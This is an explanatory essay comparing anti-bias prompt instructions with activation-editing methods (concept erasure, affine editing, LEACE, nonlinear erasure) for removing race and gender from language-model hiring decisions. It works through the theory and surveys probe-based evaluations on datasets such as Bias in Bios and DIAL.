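# Removing Unwanted Decision Factors from Language Models: Editing Internal Representations Compared with Giving Instructions

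## Instructing a model to ignore a factor, and editing the factor out

Large language models are programs that learn from text to predict what comes next, and employers use them to screen job applications. Suppose a company gives its model the same résumé twice, changing only the name from Greg to Jamal. If the model recommends interviewing Greg and rejecting Jamal, the name changed the decision. A decision factor is anything that, when changed on its own, changes a model's decision. Years of experience should be a decision factor in hiring, but race, which many readers will infer from these two names, should not.

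American employment law uses a similar test. In its 2020 *Bostock* ruling, the US Supreme Court used the but-for test to explain what it means for an employer to act "because of" sex. Under this test, a court must "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in National Law Review, *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock*).

In a paired audit, researchers submit many pairs of cases that are identical except for one attribute and compare the decisions. A single pair is weak evidence because a trivial detail can change a borderline decision. Comparing only the overall rates can mislead. If ten applicants lose an interview when the name changes and ten others gain one, the overall rate stays the same even though twenty decisions changed.

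*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes two basic ways the company can deal with a factor it does not want. It can instruct the model not to use demographic information, or it can remove the model's ability to represent that information. The same choice arises outside hiring, for instance when a model acting for a user has picked up an unintended motive.

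### Instructions

An anti-bias instruction is text in the prompt (the input the model reads before answering) that tells the model not to let a named attribute affect its decision. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, use "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion." Other versions add that discrimination is illegal, ask the model to check itself for hidden assumptions, or set out principles of fair hiring at length.

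Telling a model to ignore a name relies on its ability to follow instructions, which developers deliberately train. The name is still in the prompt, the model still processes it, and whatever the model infers from it remains available when it makes the decision. This is roughly like a judge telling jurors to disregard a remark they have all heard, which works only if they give it no weight.

### Activations and concept directions

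The other remedy changes numbers inside the model. Most language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, one component, called attention, brings in information from other tokens, and another transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the existing vector instead of replacing it. After any layer, the vector is therefore the sum of its starting value and everything the layers have added so far, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on models' internal workings.

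An activation is the vector that a model computes for a token at a given layer. Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model that Nguyen and Tan study, has 18 layers, and each activation has 2,048 numbers. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its yes or no, can contain information from the whole résumé, including the name.

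Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to a concept direction, which is a line in activation space along which the concept varies. No single one of those 2,048 numbers has to represent gender or race. The common way to find a gender direction is to run the model on many texts about women and many comparable texts about men, average each group's activations at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other. Any new activation then has a position along the resulting line, much as any house in a city has a position from south to north, however far east it is. A résumé can have a position along a race direction even if it doesn't mention race.

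Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are straight lines as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Some concepts take up several dimensions, and others follow curves. Karvonen and Marks use one direction for race and one for gender, while Nguyen and Tan look for a subspace, spanned by many directions, that encodes race.

### Three kinds of edit

In an invented example, résumés under men's names have an average position of 2 along a gender direction, and résumés under women's names have an average position of 6.

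Concept erasure transforms activations so that a given class of predictors can no longer detect a concept in them. The simplest form subtracts each activation's component along the concept direction and leaves the rest unchanged, so every résumé ends up at position 0 along that direction.

Affine concept editing also gives every résumé the same position, but uses a neutral value, here the midpoint, 4, rather than 0. Both edits close the gap along this line. Ordinary résumés may never have position 0, in which case the later layers receive unfamiliar input, while 4 lies between the two groups. Karvonen and Marks, who credit the technique to Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, choose it because it can disrupt the model's other abilities less than setting the position to 0.

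Steering adds a multiple of a concept direction to the activations to push behaviour one way. Adding 3 along a gender direction moves the men's average from 2 to 5 and the women's from 6 to 9, so the gap stays at 4. Steering along a gender direction is therefore an odd way to make a model indifferent to gender. Steering suits cases where someone wants more or less of a behaviour, such as refusing requests or flattering the user. Someone who wanted to use it to make decisions fairer would look for a direction that separates biased answers from fair ones.

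All these edits happen while the model runs and leave its weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. If an edit changes only the last token at one layer, a later layer can copy the same information again from the tokens of the name, so Karvonen and Marks apply their edits at every token and every layer.

An instruction also changes a model's activations, and through them its output, so the two remedies differ less than they appear to. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a form of steering and designs edits that imitate it. However, according to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), steering may succeed by moving a model into internal states that no prompt could produce. Edits can therefore do things that instructions can't, but they can also put a model in states it has never entered on ordinary input.

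### Three standards of success

Someone who reports that a remedy "works" may mean any of three things:

- Equal decisions: the model's decisions do not change when the attribute changes.
- Unreadability: no probe can read the attribute from the activations.
- Inertness: whatever information about the attribute is left cannot affect decisions.

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a concept from activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, while a nonlinear probe can pick up more complicated patterns. Researchers measure leakage, which is how far a probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the majority class. If 60 of 100 applicants are men, a probe that identifies gender correctly for 75 of them has a leakage of 15 percentage points. Whether a concept is unreadable depends on which classifiers are used to read it, and the technical term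 for unreadability, guardedness, takes this into account. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) defines activations as guarded against a family of classifiers when no predictor in that family can recover the erased concept better than a constant guess.

A probe can detect information inside a model that has no effect on the model's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes in three numbers and internally computes the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. Its output copies the sum of all three and ignores the other two values. A probe recovers the sum of the first two perfectly from where the network stores it, but altering that stored value would not change the output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) concludes more generally that probing cannot establish which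 information a model relies on. If a probe detects gender inside a screening model, that alone does not show that the model is biased.

Conversely, an attribute can pass a probe test and still drive decisions. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a representation is guarded against linear predictors exactly when the two groups have the same average activation, and that an attribute hidden across a whole population may remain readable among cases that share a task label. In an invented example, 80 per cent of the men in a pool are qualified and 50 per cent of the women. After an edit, qualified men are at position 10 on a line and unqualified men at 0, while qualified women are at 13 and unqualified women at 3. Both groups average 8, so a linear probe fitted to the whole pool learns nothing about gender. Among qualified people alone, however, position separates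 men from women perfectly. A later layer that responded only to positions between 9 and 12 would select every qualified man and no qualified woman.

A model can make equal decisions even when the leftover information could still affect them. It may carry the attribute through most of its layers and give it no weight at the end. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, describe this in models that judge mortgage applications. Applicants who differ only in name get the same decisions, but race remains in the activations and can change decisions when the experimenters amplify it. Whether that should worry a lender depends on whether anything in ordinary use, such as a reworded prompt or further training, could have the same effect.

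Inertness is the hardest of the three to establish. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged behaviour after deleting the information does not prove the information was unused, because the model may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another path. A paired audit is also limited, because it covers only the contexts that somebody thought to submit.

The two remedies also have different goals. An instruction is meant to make decisions equal, not to make the name unreadable inside the model, which still reads it. Erasure is meant to make the name unreadable so that the model can't use it and its decisions come out equal. *LEACE* (2023), which presents a widely used erasure method, gives as a major motivation the possibility of preventing a trained model from using a concept at all.

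### The case for each remedy

Job descriptions, company policies, résumé formats and prompts combine in more ways than anyone can test, and an instruction that works in one combination may fail in another. Karvonen and Marks reason that a model's internal representation of gender is likely to be much the same across all of them, so editing it should work even where an instruction fails. Editing should also work when an attribute is implied rather than stated. A résumé without a name may still mention Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, and if the model infers race from that, the inference should appear along the same internal direction as explicitly stated race.

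The comparison depends mainly on whether the direction is the same everywhere. Nguyen and Tan question this, asking whether a model represents race in one way across tasks and prompt formats or in several. If it uses several, a person editing the model has to handle the same open-ended variety of cases as a person writing instructions, but in internal representations, which are less familiar than text.

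Defenders of instructions point out that they are easy to add, that anyone can read and object to them, and that they require no labelled data. Barez and colleagues observe that prompting often outperforms more invasive methods of controlling behaviour, and that it improves as models get better at following instructions. They also note that models can stop following instructions over long conversations, and that an attacker who gets around the instructions has access to the unaltered model. This last weakness partly applies to edits made at run time, since the model's operator can switch them off. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that instructions and edits can be combined.

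Another view is that both remedies come too late, because the model learned to depend on the attribute during training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) traces much of this dependence to the stage when developers train a model to match human preferences. *LEACE* itself says that if erasure works poorly in practice, changing the training procedure may be the most promising option. But few users have the data and computing power to retrain a model, and Barez and colleagues report an argument that later safety training often suppresses a model's existing tendencies without removing them.

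An employer could also change the input, for example by deleting names before the model sees them, but other markers would remain. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) concerns the markers that survive anonymisation, such as stated language proficiency. An employer who deleted all of those would soon be deleting qualifications.

### Who can use which remedy

Anyone who can prompt a model can give it an instruction, but editing a model requires access to its internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access, which lets a person query a system and see its outputs, from white-box access, which extends to inner workings such as weights and activations. A company that rents a commercial model over the internet normally has only black-box access. Developers can edit their own models, and anyone with suitable hardware can edit an open-weight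 model, one whose weights the developer has published. Karvonen and Marks audited commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but because of this limit they applied their edits only to open-weight models.

Access also limits who can check the result. An outsider with black-box access can test for equal decisions by running a paired audit, but testing for unreadability or inertness requires white-box access. If a supplier claims to have erased gender from a closed model, a customer has to either trust the claim or find an auditor the supplier will let in.

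Even with full access to a model, finding a concept direction requires inputs labeled for the attribute, such as résumés with men's names and résumés with women's names. For gender and race, these sets are easy to build by swapping names. For a factor that nobody intended or has noticed yet, there is no obvious pair of groups to compare, and an instruction that names the factor is no easier to write.

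## What the theory of erasure guarantees

It can be mathematically proven that, after an edit to a model's activations, some class of predictors can no longer predict the targeted concept from them. Each proof applies only to specified data and to one place in the model. Most disagreement about erasure is about what happens outside those limits.

### Projection and affine editing

Let v be an activation and u a concept direction, scaled to length one. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results gives v·u, the activation's position along the direction. Projection is the simplest form of erasure:

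v′ = v − (v·u)u

Affine concept editing then adds back a fixed amount b:

v′ = v − (v·u)u + bu

Karvonen and Marks use the midpoint, b = ½(μ₁·u + μ₀·u), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the groups' mean activations.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the group means are (3, 1) and (1, 1). Their difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length one, so the concept varies along the first number, and the midpoint is 2. An applicant whose activation is (3.4, 0.7) moves to (2, 0.7) under the affine edit and to (0, 0.7) under projection. Each edit keeps the 0.7 and gives every applicant the same first number, so the two hide the group equally well. But if first numbers normally run from about 0.5 to 3.5, then 2 is an ordinary value, while 0 is outside the normal range.

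Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, trace this problem to earlier methods' unjustified assumption that the zero vector is a natural default at which the concept is absent. They argue that the typical level of most behaviours in a network is not "none", and that typical activations often lie far from zero. They therefore measure position from a reference point that the editor chooses, which makes it an affine function of the activation (a linear function plus a constant) and gives the method its name. They use the mean of examples that lack the behaviour as their reference point. That suits something a model either does or doesn't do, but neither gender is the absence of the other, so a midpoint between them makes more sense in hiring.

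A bad reference point can make a model's output unusable. Marshall and colleagues found that projection made one model, a recurrent network, produce nonsense. In other early trials, projection left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, though it worked on two other models. Karvonen and Marks, who ran those trials, suggest Gemma-3's unusually large activations may be the reason.

### The equal-means theorem

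*LEACE* proves that an edit makes a concept unreadable to linear predictors if and only if every group has the same mean activation after the edit. Unreadable here means that no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under any convex loss. A loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction, and it is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is the log loss that researchers use to train most probes.

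If the groups have equal means, no linear predictor can do better than the best constant guess. Replacing each person's prediction with the average prediction for their group cannot increase the total loss, because the loss function is convex (Jensen's inequality). A linear predictor's average over a group equals its prediction at the group's mean, so when the means are equal, everyone gets the same prediction. This constant prediction does at least as well as the original predictor.

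For the converse, suppose the means differ. Under log loss with two groups, the best constant guess is p, the first group's share of the population. At that guess, the gradient of the loss with respect to the predictor's weights is −p(1−p)(μ₁ − μ₀). This is not zero, so moving the weights slightly in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss below that of the best constant guess.

Many edits make the means equal. Projection along the difference in means is one of them, and so is the affine edit in the example above, which moves both means to (2, 1). LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes activations least, as measured by the average squared distance between old and new. Its formula is

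r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the mean of all activations. Reading from the right, the formula centres the activation and then multiplies it by W, a "whitening" matrix that rescales the space so that all directions vary equally and none are correlated. P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original activation. For a concept with two values, this removes a single dimension.

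Whitening helps because the theorem specifies which direction an edit must collapse but not where the edit should move the activations. Suppose an activation's first number is an applicant's seniority, which is +1 or −1, and its second number is seniority plus gender, with gender also +1 or −1 and unrelated to seniority. Only the second number correlates with gender. Projection sets that number to zero, an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with the part that seniority predicts, so both numbers now equal seniority. This removes only gender, with an average squared change of 1.

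The theorem does not quite cover the edit that Karvonen and Marks use. To limit the damage to Gemma-3, they divide each entry of the difference in means by that entry's standard deviation, then scale the result to length one. This direction generally differs from that of the difference in means, and when it does, the edit leaves the group means unequal. For example, if the means differ by (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the edit leaves a gap of (−0.4, 0.8), which a linear probe could find. Karvonen and Marks justify the edit by its effect on decisions, and they say they do not aim to remove every trace of race or gender from the model.

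### What a predictor can still read when the means are equal

Suppose two groups of equal size have activations that differ along one axis. Half of group A is at −1 and half is at +1, while everyone in group B is at 0. Both means are 0, so the theorem applies. If A is labeled 1 and B is labeled 0, guessing 0.5 for everyone gives a squared error of 0.25 per person. The linear predictor 0.5 + 0.5x, where x is the position on the axis, is exactly right about the half of A at +1 and completely wrong about the half at −1, and its average squared error is higher, at 0.375.

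Squaring the value separates the groups perfectly, since everyone in A then has 1 and everyone in B has 0. Squaring is nonlinear, like many of the operations in a language model, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

Even a linear classifier does better than chance. Assigning everyone above 0.5 to group A and everyone else to B is correct for half of A and all of B, which is 75 per cent of the people. This does not contradict the theorem, because accuracy counts all errors equally, however large, and so is not a convex loss. He and colleagues note that ranking measures also fall outside the guarantee. If three quarters of group A were at +1 and the rest at −3, its mean would still be 0, yet a random member of A would outrank a random member of B 75 per cent of the time.

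This matters for hiring because an interview decision applies a cut-off to a score. *LEACE* proves that when groups have the same mean representation, every linear score has the same average in each group. But an employer who interviews everyone scoring above 0.5 could still interview half of group A and nobody from group B. Linear guardedness therefore does not ensure equal interview rates, even when the decision uses a linear score.

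The guarantee also holds only on the data used to compute the edit. On new applicants the group means will still differ slightly, because the editor estimated them from a sample. He and colleagues show that, when the original signal is strong, the squared gap grows with the number of entries in an activation and shrinks as the sample grows, so ten times as many résumés cut it about tenfold. A common check is to train a linear probe on the data used to fit the eraser and see whether it does better than chance. They point out that a probe's failure on this check is no evidence about new data, because the eraser is mathematically guaranteed to produce that result on the data it was fitted to.

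### Kernels

An obvious fix is to let the eraser use squares too. A kernel is a measure of similarity between two vectors that equals their dot product after each is expanded into a longer list of features. For vectors of two numbers, the degree-2 polynomial kernel corresponds to a list of six features, which include the squares and the product of the two numbers. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) performs linear erasure in the expanded space by training a projection to hide the concept from a predictor, which is in turn trained to recover it. In the example above, expanding x to (x, x²) exposes the difference between the groups, so the eraser can remove it.

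A predictor that uses other features may still tell the groups apart. Suppose group A stays at −1 and +1, but three quarters of group B is now at 0, an eighth at −2 and an eighth at +2. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, so no predictor that is linear in x and x² can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. But the groups have no values in common, and the average of x⁴ is 1 in group A and 4 in group B.

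Ravfogel and colleagues met this problem when erasing gender from real text representations. Their edit protected against predictors that shared its kernel, but predictors with other kernels recovered the information. The general reason, given by Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, is that linear erasure after an expansion protects only against predictors that are linear in the expanded features. It would protect against all predictors only if the expansion happened to make the data roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped). Later layers also need a vector in the original space, so Ravfogel and colleagues train a separate network to approximate the mapping back, and the guarantee does not cover that network's errors.

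### Statistical independence

Activations are statistically independent of gender when men's and women's activations have the same distribution, not just the same mean. No predictor can then infer gender from the activations better than guessing, by any measure.

Researchers often measure departures from independence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. Ordinary covariance captures how closely weighted sums of an activation's numbers vary with the concept label. HSIC extends this to a large family of smooth functions of the activation and the label, and adds up the squared strengths of the relationships. Akbari and colleagues give the standard estimate from n examples:

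HSIC ≈ (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

K contains the similarity between each pair of activations, L contains the similarity between each pair of labels, H subtracts averages, and the trace adds up the diagonal of the result. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and label similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. The formula then equals a quarter of the difference between the average similarity of activations within groups and the average similarity of activations between groups.

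In the first example, the two people from A have values of −1 and +1, and the two from B both have 0. A Gaussian kernel can give a similarity of 1 to identical values, 0.37 to values one apart and 0.02 to values two apart. The average similarity is then 0.75 within groups (counting each person's similarity to themselves) and 0.37 between groups, so HSIC is about 0.10. With a plain dot product instead, both averages are 0 and so is HSIC, which is why linear methods miss the difference. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, meaning that it can distinguish any two distributions. With characteristic kernels, HSIC is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

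Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, take a related approach that compares the groups' distributions directly. They learn a projection that makes the distributions as similar as possible, and the user chooses how many dimensions it keeps. They insist that erasure must be irreversible, and criticise earlier methods for learning reversible functions, since an edit that can be undone exactly does not remove the concept. They also offer a version that begins with a LEACE step, because approximately matching whole distributions does not guarantee exactly equal means.

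Independence is a property of the whole population, which nobody observes, so a low HSIC on a sample is evidence of independence but doesn't prove it. Akbari and colleagues explain that the functions have to be smooth because a complicated enough function can fit a pattern in any finite sample, even between unrelated variables. They therefore assume that any real dependence is smooth too. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering the concept without damaging the activations, unless the editor knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find it.

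### A theorem for nonlinear erasure

Independence alone is easy to achieve, since replacing every activation with random noise would guarantee it. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) give conditions under which erasure removes only the concept. They assume that some process combines the concept C with everything else, U, to produce the original representation X. An encoder turns X into an erased representation Z, and a decoder tries to rebuild X from Z and the true value of C.

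The theorem assumes that Z is independent of the concept C and that the decoder can rebuild X perfectly from Z and C. If both conditions hold, no predictor can learn anything about C from Z, and no other representation computed from X and independent of C retains more information about X. For example, if C is gender and the decoder needs only Z and the word "woman" to restore the original exactly, then the encoder discarded nothing except gender.

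The proof uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. When Z is independent of C, the information that Z retains about X is

I(X;Z) = H(X|C) − H(X|Z,C)

The first term is the uncertainty about X for someone who knows the concept, and no encoder can change it. The second is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also has Z. Perfect reconstruction makes the second term zero, so Z retains as much information about X as possible.

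The result assumes that U is independent of C, so the concept must be unrelated to everything worth keeping. It also assumes that different combinations of U and C produce different representations. The proofs treat all these quantities as discrete to keep the mathematics simple, although real activations are continuous.

Training may not satisfy the two conditions, because it minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of HSIC(Z, C) on a finite sample and can stop at an imperfect solution. Simai and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case, that Z still preserves U closely if reconstruction is nearly perfect and small errors in X never correspond to large errors in U. This result does not use independence and does not limit how much of the concept remains readable. When training falls short, the theory therefore still supports the claim that the useful content survived, but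 showing that the concept is gone depends on tests with probes.

A language model's later layers also cannot use the erased representation Z directly. One solution is to decode every applicant's Z with the same value of C, much as affine editing gives everyone the same position along a line. The result depends only on Z, so it would also be independent of the concept. However, Simai and colleagues found in text-generation experiments that small reconstruction errors could build up from word to word. They therefore keep the original activation and add only the difference between two decodings, one with the desired value of C and one with the original value. Any part of the activation that the decoder failed to rebuild stays in place, including any trace of the concept in that part.

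### When the concept overlaps with something worth keeping

In a real pool of applicants, few qualifications are independent of race or gender. A mention of Morehouse College, for example, can indicate race, but Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also indicate prestige, region and academic focus. An employer who wants to remove race and keep schooling therefore can't classify the mention as entirely one or the other. To limit this overlap in their experiments, Karvonen and Marks compare Morehouse and Howard with two mostly white universities of similar standing in the same cities.

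*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates that a perfectly erased representation can retain at most H(X|A) bits of information about the original representation X, where A is the erased concept. Suppose there are eight equally common kinds of résumé, four used only by men and four only by women. Identifying one takes three bits, and one of those bits is gender, so perfect erasure leaves at most two. Keeping more than the limit leaks at least one bit about the concept for every extra bit kept. The calculation assumes a finite set of representations, none of which occurs in more than one group, and the limit is not always attainable. The calculation also counts all bits equally, so it doesn't show whether the lost bit mattered for the job.

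Simai and colleagues simulated the overlap with artificial data. They tried to preserve three random numbers while erasing a concept with four values, which depended on the first number to a degree they controlled. At every level of dependence, a nonlinear probe's accuracy in predicting the concept after erasure stayed close to chance, which was 25 per cent. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable. The first number became gradually harder to recover as the overlap grew, but most of it was still recoverable at moderate levels. In this simulation, a small violation of the assumption did little damage, and the damage fell on the overlapping part. The experimenters knew which part that was, but an employer would have to work it out.

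He and colleagues prove that overlap forces a choice between making a factor unreadable across the whole pool and making it unreadable among equally qualified people. In the earlier invented example, 80 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women were qualified, and qualified people scored ten points higher than unqualified people. If the score ignored gender among equally qualified people, men would average 8 and women 5. Linear guardedness across the pool requires equal averages. The edit in that example equalised them by putting women three points above equally qualified men, which made gender readable among people with the same qualification. An edit could instead widen the gap between qualified and unqualified people in one group, but this would also reveal gender among people with the same qualification. The only other option is to remove the linear information about qualification.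 Requiring full statistical independence creates the same conflict.

A variant of LEACE equalises the mean representations of men and women separately among qualified people and among unqualified people. The overall gap between men and women remains, because it reflects the difference in qualifications. Whether an employer should prefer this variant depends on whether the employer considers the qualification itself fair, which can't be proved mathematically.

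Overlap also means that a perfectly erased representation can fail a paired audit. Suppose the men in a pool have one, two or three years of training and the women have two, three or four, with each amount equally common within its group. An encoder could record only whether each person's training is low, middle or high for their gender. This record is independent of gender, and anyone who knows the gender can recover the exact number of years, so it meets both of Simai and colleagues' conditions. But a man with two years counts as middle, and the same application under a woman's name counts as low. A model that selected only middle and high applicants for interview would change its decision when the name changed.

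Name-swapped data avoids this problem. If every application appears once under a man's name and once under a woman's, the applicant's training and everything else in the application have the same distribution in both groups, so the independence assumption holds by design. Karvonen and Marks find their directions in similar synthetic scenarios that vary the person's demographics. But any guarantee then applies only to the swapped pairs. In the employer's actual pool, men and women may still differ on average in training, and a probe could use that difference to guess gender.

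### Why later layers can recover the concept

The theorems above concern a vector at one point in a computation, but a language model keeps computing after the edit, and the concept can return. One way this happens is that the model copies the concept from unedited tokens, as described earlier. Karvonen and Marks edit every token at every layer, but this prevents such copying only for the part of the concept that lies along the directions they edit.

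The concept can also return when an edit covers every token at one layer. In the first example, with group A at −1 and +1 and group B at 0, no linear predictor did better than chance under a convex loss. The next layer can use two ordinary neurons to convert each value to its absolute value. Group A's mean is then 1 and group B's is 0, so a linear probe at that layer separates them perfectly. The edit had left the information in a form that linear predictors could not use, and the next layer converted it to one they could.

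Full independence would prevent this, because if everything a later layer receives is independent of the concept, nothing the layer computes from it can depend on the concept. But the tokens' activations must be independent of the concept when taken together, not just individually. He and colleagues describe two independent fair bits, like two coin flips. Knowing whether the flips match reveals nothing about either one until you learn the other. Similarly, one token's activation could hold a random bit while another's records whether that bit matches the applicant's gender. Each activation alone would be independent of gender, but attention could combine the two to recover it.

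*LEACE* points out that changing activations at one layer changes the inputs to every later layer, so an eraser computed from the unedited model may miss the concept once earlier edits are in place. Its solution, concept scrubbing, goes through the layers in order and computes each layer's edit from the activations produced with all earlier edits applied.

Concept scrubbing is practical only if each edit is small. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes the directions it finds. *LEACE* tested this method by erasing 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from a single layer. After 20 rounds, it had removed 360 dimensions and the concept was still partly readable, whereas the LEACE method removed only 17 dimensions. The same paper reports that repeating the older method across many layers damages the model so much that its output becomes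 gibberish.

Scrubbing with LEACE guarantees that linear predictors cannot recover the protected attribute at any layer it edits. This guarantee does not extend to nonlinear predictors or to data other than that used to fit the edits. *LEACE* does not test how much a model recomputes the attribute from other tokens, but it raises the possibility that a model trained with scrubbing in place would learn to represent the attribute entirely nonlinearly.

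A proof about group means requires a group label for each activation, but in a language model it isn't obvious whether the activation for the token "managed" in a woman's résumé should be labeled female. Karvonen and Marks average over all token positions in each group's texts. Making those averages equal would not ensure equal averages at the last token, where the model produces its yes-or-no answer.

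### Instructions

No comparable theorem exists for instructions. The erasure proofs work because an edit is a formula whose effect on a set of activations follows from algebra. An anti-bias instruction affects the decision through billions of learned weights, in combination with the rest of the prompt, and no known calculation shows in advance that it will equalise decisions for a given set of applicants.

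This advantage of erasure is limited because an employer mainly needs to know about decisions, and only experiments can show how either erasure or instructions affect those. Linear guardedness allows groups to have different interview rates when there is a cut-off. If everything that feeds into the decision were fully independent of the erased attribute, the groups' rates would be equal across the pool, but changing an applicant's name could still change an individual decision. No existing method can certify that a working language model has reached full independence.

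## How much probes recover after erasure

No proof covers a working language model, so researchers test erasure by trying to recover the erased information. They erase gender or race from a set of text representations, then train new classifiers to detect it. Until recently, the classifiers usually succeeded. The best erasure methods of 2026 bring the classifiers' accuracy close to chance, but they also remove some other information, and these results come from tests much simpler than a hiring decision.

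### The standard experiment

Experimenters run many short texts through a frozen language model, one whose weights do not change, and save one vector for each text. For BERT, an older Google model that remains the usual test case, they take the 768-number vector from a marker token at the start of the text. For most other models, they average the activations of all the tokens. They then fit an eraser to the vectors and their gender labels, apply it, and train two new probes on the resulting vectors. One probe predicts gender and the other predicts something useful, such as the person's profession.

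Each eraser, or each strength setting of one eraser, can be plotted as a point on a graph with gender accuracy on the horizontal axis and profession accuracy on the vertical axis. The best results are at the top left, with low gender accuracy and high profession accuracy. An eraser that replaced every vector with zeros would hide gender perfectly but land at the bottom left, because it would destroy the profession information too.

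The most common dataset, Bias in Bios, contains about 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labelled with one of 28 professions and a gender, male or female. Before erasure, probes on BERT's vectors identify gender 99.4 per cent of the time and profession 80 per cent of the time. The high accuracy for gender is unsurprising, since many biographies say "he" or "she". About 54 per cent of the biographies describe men, so a probe that always answers "man" is right about 54 per cent of the time. A gender accuracy of 56 per cent after erasure therefore means a leakage of about 2 percentage points.

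The other common dataset, DIAL, consists of tweets in African-American English or Standard American English. A statistical technique inferred each tweet's dialect label from its words and the writer's location, and researchers use these labels as a stand-in for race, which the writers were not asked to report. The useful task is to predict either whether a tweet is happy or sad or whether it mentions another user. The happy and sad labels come from emojis, which are deleted from the text. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, explain that they chose such harmless tasks because they knew of no suitable public data on credit, insurance or hiring.

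### Early erasers and what they left behind

Elazar and Goldberg first showed that a network readily encodes an attribute that its task doesn't require. They trained a small network to classify tweets as happy or sad, using data in which dialect and mood were unrelated. A new classifier could identify the dialect from the network's internal vectors 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

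Elazar and Goldberg then tried to remove the dialect by adversarial training. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the dialect from the first network's vectors, while the first network is trained to make those predictions fail. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49 per cent, so the removal seemed complete. But when they froze the first network and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary on the same data, it reached 56 per cent. On tweets that had not been used to train the first network, a new classifier reached 59.7 per cent.

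Information probably leaked because the first network was trained against only one adversary, which was still learning. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and multiple adversaries reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it. Experimenters therefore now train new probes after the erasure is finished.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found a similar problem in word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. They tested two methods of removing gender bias. The first set the position of gender-neutral words along a "he" minus "she" direction to zero. The second trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in a single number, which users could discard. They took the 5,000 words that had originally leaned most strongly towards either gender, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the rest. It identified the original leaning of 88.9 per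 cent of the test words after the first method and 96.5 per cent after the second. Without debiasing, the figures were above 98 per cent.

Debiasing left similarly stereotyped words close together. "Nurse", for example, was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier could learn from such clusters to favour men without using any explicitly gendered word. However, the percentages they report cover the most stereotyped words and would probably be lower for the vocabulary as a whole.

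*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which removes one linear probe's direction after another. One round is not enough because several directions can each carry part of the attribute, but the method also needs many rounds partly because it chooses directions poorly. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only the difference between the group means. As the equal-means theorem predicts, this single projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection. It also disturbed the similarities between other words less. Neither method is designed to stop nonlinear probes.

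### Stronger erasers and stronger probes

FaRM (2022) and its successor KRaM (2023) aim to stop nonlinear probes from recovering the erased information. Both train a neural network to spread out the vectors within each group until the group no longer forms a recognisable cluster. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared them with LEOPARD, their own distribution-matching projection.

On Bias in Bios, FaRM, KRaM and LEOPARD all came close to hiding gender from the probes, but FaRM and KRaM destroyed much more of the information about professions. After KRaM, probes identified gender 56.4 per cent of the time and profession 51.4 per cent of the time. After LEOPARD, which kept 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, the figures were 55.9 and 65.5 per cent. The older methods did better on DIAL, where they reduced dialect accuracy from 88 per cent to 53.7 and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9. LEOPARD's best version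 left dialect accuracy at 57.2 per cent and sentiment accuracy at 70.2. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute LEOPARD's weaker result to its use of a projection, which has to remove many dimensions to hide a concept that the model encodes nonlinearly.

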